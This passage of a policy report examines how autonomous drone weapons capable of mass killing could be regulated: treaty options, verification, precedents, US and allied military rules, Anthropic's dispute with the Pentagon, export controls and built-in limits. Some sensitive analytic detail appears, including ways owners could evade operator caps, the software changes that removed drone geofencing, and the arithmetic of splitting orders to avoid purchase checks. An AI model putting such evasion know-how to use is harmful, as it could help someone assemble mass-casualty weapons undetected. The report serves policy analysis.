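| A person sets the mission and can stop it | Permits it, if the targets are lawful | Legal |
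| Cap on attacks per operator | Makes a large attack need many operators | Legal only with many operators |
| Status as a weapon of mass destruction | Adds stigma, but bans it only on the seabed and in space | Depends on the definition |

A ban on targeting people would address such weapons most directly, because it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The December draft came close to such a ban by advising states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". But it listed this as one measure among several, and in September Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) still called for an explicit prohibition.

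The ban on unpredictable systems would rule out fewer weapons as the technology improved. Today a large fleet of drones would probably count as unpredictable, because identical drones can all make the same mistake at once. A government that solved this problem would have a stronger legal case for a more dangerous weapon.

A requirement for human control could mean very different things. If a person has to approve every target, 100,000 attacks require 100,000 decisions. At 20 seconds each, the time some Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name from the Lavender system, about 560 people could finish in an hour. At five minutes each, finishing in an hour would take more than 8,000 people. A rule that required approval but not a proper check would therefore be only a modest obstacle. If control means that one commander sets the limits of the mission and can call it off, a single person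 could still launch the whole fleet.

Only a limit on numbers deals directly with scalability. According to Human Rights Watch, the draft under discussion on 1 September included restrictions on the scale of an operation and the number of engagements, but the December version had given no figures. If a treaty allowed ten autonomous attacks per operator and each attack killed one person, killing 100,000 people would take 10,000 operators. At the rates seen in Ukraine, 4 to 25 missions per death, it would take 40,000 to 250,000. The upper figure is larger than the estimated number of participants in the Rwandan genocide.

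Armed forces that expect to be outnumbered would resist such a cap, because they want autonomous weapons so that they can do more with fewer people. Owners could also evade the cap by registering clerks as operators, or remove it from the software as soon as a war began.

Zachary Kallenborn has proposed treating armed, fully autonomous swarms as WMD, but the two treaties that would then apply cover only the seabed and outer space. A seabed ban might give missile submarines some protection from underwater swarms. Swarms on land would still be legal, although governments could use the WMD label to justify trade controls or punishment. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn suggests that an attack on civilians with 10,000 drones might merit military intervention, while an attack on a base with two drones probably would not.

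### Could an owner convert a fleet built to attack vehicles?

A ban on targeting people would still allow states to build millions of autonomous drones to attack tanks and lorries. Many of these drones would have the same kinds of motor, camera and processor as anti-personnel weapons, and an explosion that wrecks a lorry can also kill someone standing nearby. The main difference between the two kinds of weapon would be the target profile in their software.

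An owner who turned such a fleet against people would keep much of its lethality but could find it harder to target chosen individuals than people in general, because drones designed to spot lorries from high above a road might lack the cameras and data to identify anyone.

Some anti-vehicle fleets could kill large numbers of people without being converted, because people travel in cars and buses. Attacking civilian vehicles is already illegal, but a ban on targeting people would not remove the weapons that can do it.

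Other weapons are much harder to convert. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, for example, would need new sensors to hunt people. A treaty might therefore permit weapons that can detect only machines and restrict those with cameras. Armies would object that cameras also help a weapon avoid civilians, and nearly every cheap drone has a camera.

### Checking the software

Treaty inspectors could not tell whether a drone is autonomous by looking at it. Kallenborn calls verification "highly difficult" because full autonomy exists mainly in code. A drone that a pilot flies over a video link can be running self-targeting software hours later. Even if inspectors could examine the code, the owner could replace it after they left.

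Governments had a chance to notice and respond to violations of nuclear treaties because building a missile or enriching uranium takes months or years and requires large facilities. A government that already had a million remotely piloted drones with suitable hardware could make them autonomous far more quickly by changing their software.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armed forces keep a sealed record of what an operator saw and ordered before each attack. An international body would hold a digital fingerprint of the record so that the state could not alter it undetected. Ukraine's video checks of its drone strikes show that an army can keep records on a large scale. But Ukrainian crews want their strikes seen because they earn rewards for verified hits. A government planning a massacre would have a strong reason to switch the recording off.

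Such records would work best against gradual evasion, such as when an army claims to review each target but approves thousands a minute. They would do little about a single surprise attack, because investigators could examine the records only afterwards. Drones beyond radio range would also have difficulty sending pictures for a person to approve.

Kallenborn suggests building controls into the weapon, such as requiring operators to identify themselves before it can fire. A firing circuit with no connection to the targeting software would be stronger, because new software alone could not bypass it. An owner could replace the circuit, but doing so across a whole fleet would take longer than updating software and would leave physical evidence.

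Inspectors would not have to examine every drone. If a fraction f of a declared fleet broke the rules and inspectors picked n drones at random, the chance that they would find at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If one drone in a hundred violated the rules, inspecting 300 would give about a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. But this works only if the inspectors can recognise the violation and the owner has declared every store. Türkiye has already said on record that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data.

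A limit on all armed drones would avoid the software problem, because it would apply whether a person or software chose the targets. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which inspectors and satellites could count. But Ukraine alone can make more than 8 million small attack drones a year. An estimate 5 percent too low would miss 400,000 of them, twice the number Aguirre thought would be enough to kill 100,000 people.

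Inspectors might do better by monitoring military explosives and fuzes, which civilian drones do not need. This would not show whether weapons are autonomous, but it could expose a very large stockpile. Neither Russia nor Ukraine seems likely to accept such inspections during the war.

### Lessons from earlier treaties

The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. Governments adopted it in 1995, before armies had used such weapons widely, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The protocol doesn't provide for inspections, yet no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon. Armies gave up little, because they could already shoot the soldiers they would have blinded. Deliberate blinding also disgusted the public. Autonomous weapons could offer far greater military benefits. Many people find them frightening, but the injuries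 they cause look like those from ordinary explosives.

The protocol also bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so armies kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. In den Bosch's group rejected a definition based on a weapon's purpose and chose one based on what it can do. That makes it harder to excuse a weapon by saying it was designed for something else, but it also brings many more existing weapons into the discussion, which gives more governments a reason to object.

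Antena 3 reports that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating a weapon in the past 30 years. Its 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war, not restricting weapons. States that wanted stronger rules therefore used separate treaties to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

The mine treaty bans mines designed to be set off by people but allows those designed for vehicles, which is nearly the same line that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would draw. But a mine that needs the weight of a vehicle to set it off is physically different from one that a footstep can trigger, while a prohibited drone and a permitted one may differ only by a software file. Members of the mine treaty also destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and others could watch them do it.

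Many countries gave up mines because of the stigma when they saw little need for them, but the stigma had less effect on countries that feared an invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Armies facing a similar threat are likely to value autonomous drones at least as much as mines.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of relying on stigma without inspections. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because germs were unreliable weapons and the country had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty, then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Like drone software, biological research has many legitimate uses, and a hidden weapons project can look much like ordinary research.

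The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the strongest verification of the four. Inspectors visit chemical plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, so the system did not stop a determined government, though it did make such use easier to prove.

The convention deals with dual use by letting countries hold toxic chemicals only in types and amounts that fit permitted purposes. It would be hard to set a similar limit for drones, because fighting a war with them is itself a permitted purpose and Ukraine uses up millions of them. The limit might work better for countries at peace, since a small state with five million anti-personnel drones and no war to fight would have to explain why it needed them.

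| Weapon | Military value compared with autonomous weapons | Ease of verification | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Much lower | The protocol has no inspections | Strong before wide use |
| Anti-personnel mines | Lower for most armies | Easier, because the mines differ physically | Strong, but weaker under threat of invasion |
| Biological weapons | Lower, because they are hard to control | Similar or harder | Very strong |
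| Chemical weapons | Lower against a protected army | Easier, with factory inspections | Very strong after the First World War |

None of these cases matches autonomous weapons on all three counts. A ban can hold without verification, as the blinding-laser protocol seems to have done. The prospects are worse when a weapon also has high military value, as autonomous weapons do.

### The case against a treaty

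Opponents can point out that a treaty would add little to the law against the worst uses. Genocide and the murder of civilians are already crimes, and a protocol on drones is unlikely to stop a ruler willing to commit them. Governments that obeyed would give up weapons that less scrupulous rivals could keep in secret. This objection is stronger when cheating is harder to detect.

A ban could also lead to more deaths. Russia argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons may reduce civilian harm, and the argument deserves consideration even though Russia has little credibility on the subject. An accurate autonomous drone might replace artillery that would destroy a whole street. Defenders may also need autonomy, because nobody could approve thousands of interceptions one by one during a mass attack. A ban limited to weapons that target people would largely allow such defenses, since interceptors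 attack machines, but a strict rule on human control would not.

A weak treaty is also dangerous, because if it permitted any system with a responsible commander and an off switch, governments could present enormous fleets as lawful and responsible. In 2021, after an earlier Review Conference had failed, Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* quoted a campaigner who called the CCW a dead end and wanted willing states to agree first and then pressure the others. That could produce stronger rules, but countries with the largest drone industries might ignore them. The General Assembly could start such negotiations by majority vote. It approved the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus, but the United States and Russia still have not ratified it.

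The best reply is that a treaty could matter long before a ruler decides on a massacre. Most states and companies are not planning one, and a ban on making and selling anti-personnel autonomous weapons could keep them from building the stockpiles such a ruler would need. Stuart Russell's comparison with assault rifles supports this point, because so many killers could get those rifles only after they were widely and legally produced. This reply depends on rules about production, the subject of the paragraph that in den Bosch deleted. It is also much weaker for Russia, the United States and China, which can make such weapons themselves and have shown little willingness to give them up.

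A treaty would come late in any case. The chemical weapons treaty took more than four years to enter into force after governments began signing it, and the blinding-laser protocol took almost three after its adoption. If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028 and governments then move as quickly as they did on lasers, the protocol would probably not take effect before 2031.

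## What can governments and companies control on their own?

A treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely to bind anyone before 2031, and the countries that make the most armed drones might never join it. Governments already license exports and make rules for their own armed forces, while companies choose what they sell and to whom. Each of these controls applies to only some of the people who could build a weapon capable of mass killing.

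### The American rules on approval and testing

The United States has the most detailed public rules, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires them to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. The directive does not require a human "in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that phrase never appeared in the department's policy.

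Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before full development begins, and three must approve it again before the military can use it. They check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for the risk to people who are not targets, and that it will stay within the area and time its operators intend. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or ask an operator what to do. Testers must also try it against opponents who adapt.

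Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against missiles. But the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on objects, so a new autonomous weapon designed to attack people would need the full review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its owner substantially changes its targets, so the army would need one to convert drones from hunting lorries to hunting people.

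But an attack on chosen individuals might avoid the review. The directive exempts "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only individuals or specific groups that an operator has selected. As with the UN experts' definition, an officer could claim that loading photographs into the drones counts as selecting the targets.

The boundaries of a "specific group" are also unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the formation.

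The directive does little about scalability because it sets no limit on how many copies of an approved weapon the forces may buy, or how many one person may launch. It also binds only the defence department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has taken an active part in American drone strikes. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

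Testing should reduce accidents, but it can also make a mass weapon more practical, because an army that finds and fixes the errors its drones share will have a more dependable fleet.

### Pressure to move faster

The current directive dates from January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), that revision clarified the earlier review process without adding major new limits. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

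The memorandum calls for both reliable, controllable AI and faster adoption with fewer barriers. Faster adoption currently has more momentum. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, complaining that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon wants the command to start work by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

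Oversight has fewer resources. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

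Congress could make the rules harder to change. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would keep the directive's review, require a way to stop each weapon and make the armed forces record how it selects targets. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's test office to check the weapons, although the department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a robotics command with authority to run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That command might then help decide whether drones were ready while under pressure to deliver them quickly.

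### What other armed forces have promised

Britain comes closest to renouncing such weapons. In 2022 its government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also said that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". Rules from November 2024 make named senior officers responsible for the risks of military AI. But a later government could drop the 2022 policy, and "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American standard.

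China said in a 2021 position paper that weapons with AI should remain under human control, but it has not published a review procedure comparable to the American one. Russia's defence ministry adopted a policy on AI weapons in 2022, and Russian diplomats cite it as evidence that national rules are enough. Outsiders cannot check how either country applies its principles.

Ukraine does not appear to have published a detailed rule on when a drone may choose its own target. Ukraine and Britain have endorsed a non-binding American declaration on responsible military AI, but China and Russia have not. Ukraine has little reason to limit these weapons while it is fighting for survival and Russia is testing them too.

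These policies can restrict weapons that already exist. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the head of the American company Anduril said an operator must approve each attack by its Altius drone, even though the drone can find and track targets by itself. Such a rule could prevent accidents and unauthorised attacks as long as the armed forces want to follow it, but a leader who had decided on a massacre could cancel it.

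### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies also restrict military uses of their products. OpenAI's general rules, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to use its services to develop or use weapons. After protests by its staff, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew the promise in February 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama models bans military use, though since November 2024 Meta has made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Meta cannot easily enforce the ban, because anyone can download the models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one.

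The hardest test of such rules began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve its reliability.

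The department's spokesman said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The two sides' stated positions on the weapons were therefore fairly close, and their main disagreement was over who should have the final say.

In March the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In court, the government argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that an operation under consideration would break Claude's terms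 of use.

Anthropic said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy. A federal court in California agreed in August and struck down one of the designations. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law did not require malicious intent, while the dissenting judge thought that it did, like the first. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not alter the model after delivery.

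Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). About eight months after the designation, a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The clause it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit is therefore only as strong as the Pentagon's policy, which does not require a person to approve every target.

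The June memorandum makes it even harder for a company to refuse. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy. A reasonable argument for this is that a supplier able to switch off a weapon during a war would have power nobody elected it to hold. But the policy also removes a possible check on a government that gives unlawful orders.

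### Can rules for large models restrain a small drone?

Even if every large AI company refused to help with autonomous weapons, a drone could still run software much smaller than a large language model. A program that recognises people and vehicles in video may have only a few million parameters, the numbers set during training. At one byte each, they would take up about as much memory as a photograph on a phone. A large language model can have hundreds of billions, far too many for a small drone's computer.

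Recognition software also doesn't have to come from a weapons developer. As *Warfare* points out, self-driving cars and weapons use similar computer vision, though they may learn from different images, so companies that improve civilian products also advance military ones. Russell thinks there is no practical way to stop the code from spreading once someone has adapted it for killing. He has asked professional societies for computer scientists to ban their members from developing software that can choose to kill people. Such a ban might make skilled engineers harder to hire, but it would bind only those who cared about their membership.

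Before the drones take off, an attacker who wants to kill thousands of particular people needs to know who they are, what they look like and where they live. A large model could still help extract this from messages, photographs and public records, much as the Lavender system reportedly turned surveillance data into a list of suspects. Anthropic's rule against mass surveillance might therefore do more to obstruct a selective attack than its rule about weapons. Privacy laws that limit access to face databases and location records would also help, although a government that attacked its own people would already hold many of those records.

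Large models could also write software and plan deliveries for a small group that lacked engineers. A company that runs its model on its own computers can look for such requests and close the accounts that make them, but it cannot do this for models that people have downloaded.

### Chips, motors and batteries

Russell concludes that governments should control the drones and their parts, because nobody can contain the software. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, disagree. They call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile and expect autonomous weapons to spread around the world. They would rather regulate weapons research and military datasets, and make armed forces disclose how autonomous their weapons are.

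Good evidence supports their pessimism. Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets using a computing module from the American company Nvidia. In 2022, researchers at RUSI, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components. DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, yet both armies still use its drones in large numbers. Many of these parts and drones are ordinary civilian goods, which resellers in other countries can send on.

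Export rules also miss most small drones. Forty-two countries coordinate controls on military and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. It covers drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46 kilometres per hour. DJI rates the Mini 5 Pro for 36 minutes and winds of about 43 kilometres per hour, so it seems to fall just outside the rule. In any case, China, where DJI is based, does not belong to the group.

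China could restrict supplies more effectively than anyone else. Its companies dominate the market for small civilian drones, and its factories produce most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and about nine-tenths of the strong magnets that small electric motors need. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that depended on a Chinese battery supplier, and Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone. This suggests that cutting off a single part can quickly hold back a manufacturer that has no substitute.

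But China's power over suppliers does not restrain China itself. It also weakens each time China uses it, because other countries build their own factories. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components. The delivery was a tiny share of Ukraine's output, but it shows that a country at war can begin to replace Chinese parts.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues are probably right that controls cannot keep autonomous weapons from determined states. Russell's proposals have the narrower aim of stopping terrorists and other non-state groups from assembling very large numbers of them. He accepts that there is no obvious way to prevent a few homemade weapons, and that these might raise the death toll of an atrocity from tens to hundreds.

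### Watching for very large orders

Russell wants makers of civilian drones to check who their customers are, much as banks do, and intelligence agencies to look for anyone who buys parts in bulk or sets up an assembly line. He compares this with the rules that limit how much uranium a person may buy. The chemicals used in homemade bombs, which many farmers and gardeners also buy, are a closer comparison. Shops in the European Union must report suspicious purchases of these chemicals.

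Such checks work much better against large plots than small ones. Suppose sellers investigate any order for more than 100 drones, and each smaller order has an independent 1 percent chance of leading to a report to the police. An attacker who wanted 200,000 drones, the number in Anthony Aguirre's estimate for killing 100,000 people, would have to place at least 2,000 small orders. The chance that none of them led to a report would be:

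0.99^2000 ≈ 0.000000002

That is about two in a billion. Two orders would have been enough for the 150 drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, and there would have been a 98 percent chance that nobody reported either.

A report helps only if someone acts on it, and the Russian authorities missed several warnings before Operation Spiderweb. Sellers would also have to share information, or an attacker could avoid notice by spreading the orders among hundreds of shops. Separate motors and batteries would be harder to monitor than whole drones because they go into so many other products. Even so, a terrorist group would find it very hard to buy hundreds of thousands of drones unnoticed, although a government could order them openly for its army.

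Russell adds that these checks are pointless if arms companies sell autonomous weapons directly to armed groups. He cites the Turkish Kargu, which reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo. Export licences for finished weapons therefore matter at least as much as checks on hobby drones, but the governments that issue them may want the sale or support the buyer.

### Limits inside the drone

Manufacturers could also build limits into drones. Russell suggests geofencing, which stops a drone from entering certain areas, and a hardware kill switch. For remotely piloted weapons, he favours a firing circuit with no link to the onboard processors.

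Geofencing, which uses software to keep drones out of restricted areas, could stop a careless hobbyist but probably not a skilled attacker. For years DJI's drones would not enter many restricted areas unless the user obtained permission, but some users altered the software to remove these blocks. In January 2025 the company itself replaced most of them in the United States with warnings and left the decision to the pilot. People who build drones from parts need not install geofencing at all.

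A radio kill switch also cannot stop a drone that isn't receiving signals, and if one signal could disable a million drones, anyone who stole the code could disable them too. The June memorandum bars companies from controlling such a switch in American military AI, though the armed forces could still have one.

A built-in timer can limit how long a weapon operates, without needing a radio. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already requires time limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A small drone's battery already limits a single flight, so a timer would matter mainly for drones that land and wait for victims, or for drones in storage. Drones that stopped working unless several officials renewed their permission each month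 would be less useful to a thief or a rebellious officer, but this would not restrain a government whose officials all agreed to renew it.

### Which technical limits could controls reinforce?

Some technical limits on a mass weapon have no control to reinforce them, because civilian industries or armies' own safety tests are steadily removing those limits. The table also lists two limits that come from factories and people.

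| Limit on the weapon | Control that could reinforce it | Whom it binds | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight energy | None: phones and cars drive battery research | Nobody | |
| Range and weather | Export licences for longer-flying drones | Exporters in participating countries | Many small drones fall outside the rules |
| On-board computing | Export controls on computing modules | Chip makers and dealers | Resellers pass on civilian parts |
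| Recognition of chosen people | Privacy law and AI companies' bans on surveillance | Companies and their customers | Governments hold their own records |
| Errors shared by every copy | None: testing helps the owner remove them | Nobody | |
| Navigation without satellites | None: civilian cameras and maps keep improving | Nobody | |
| Coordination under jamming | None aimed at this ability | Nobody | |
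| Reliability of a large fleet | None: testing makes the fleet more dependable | Nobody | |
| Delivery over long distances | Customs and cargo checks | Shippers and smugglers | Officers open few containers |
| Number of drones | Customer checks and limits on supplies of parts | Civilian makers and private buyers | Governments can use their own factories |
| People needed to approve and launch an attack | Military rules on human judgement | The armed forces that adopt them | Leaders can waive or rewrite the rules |
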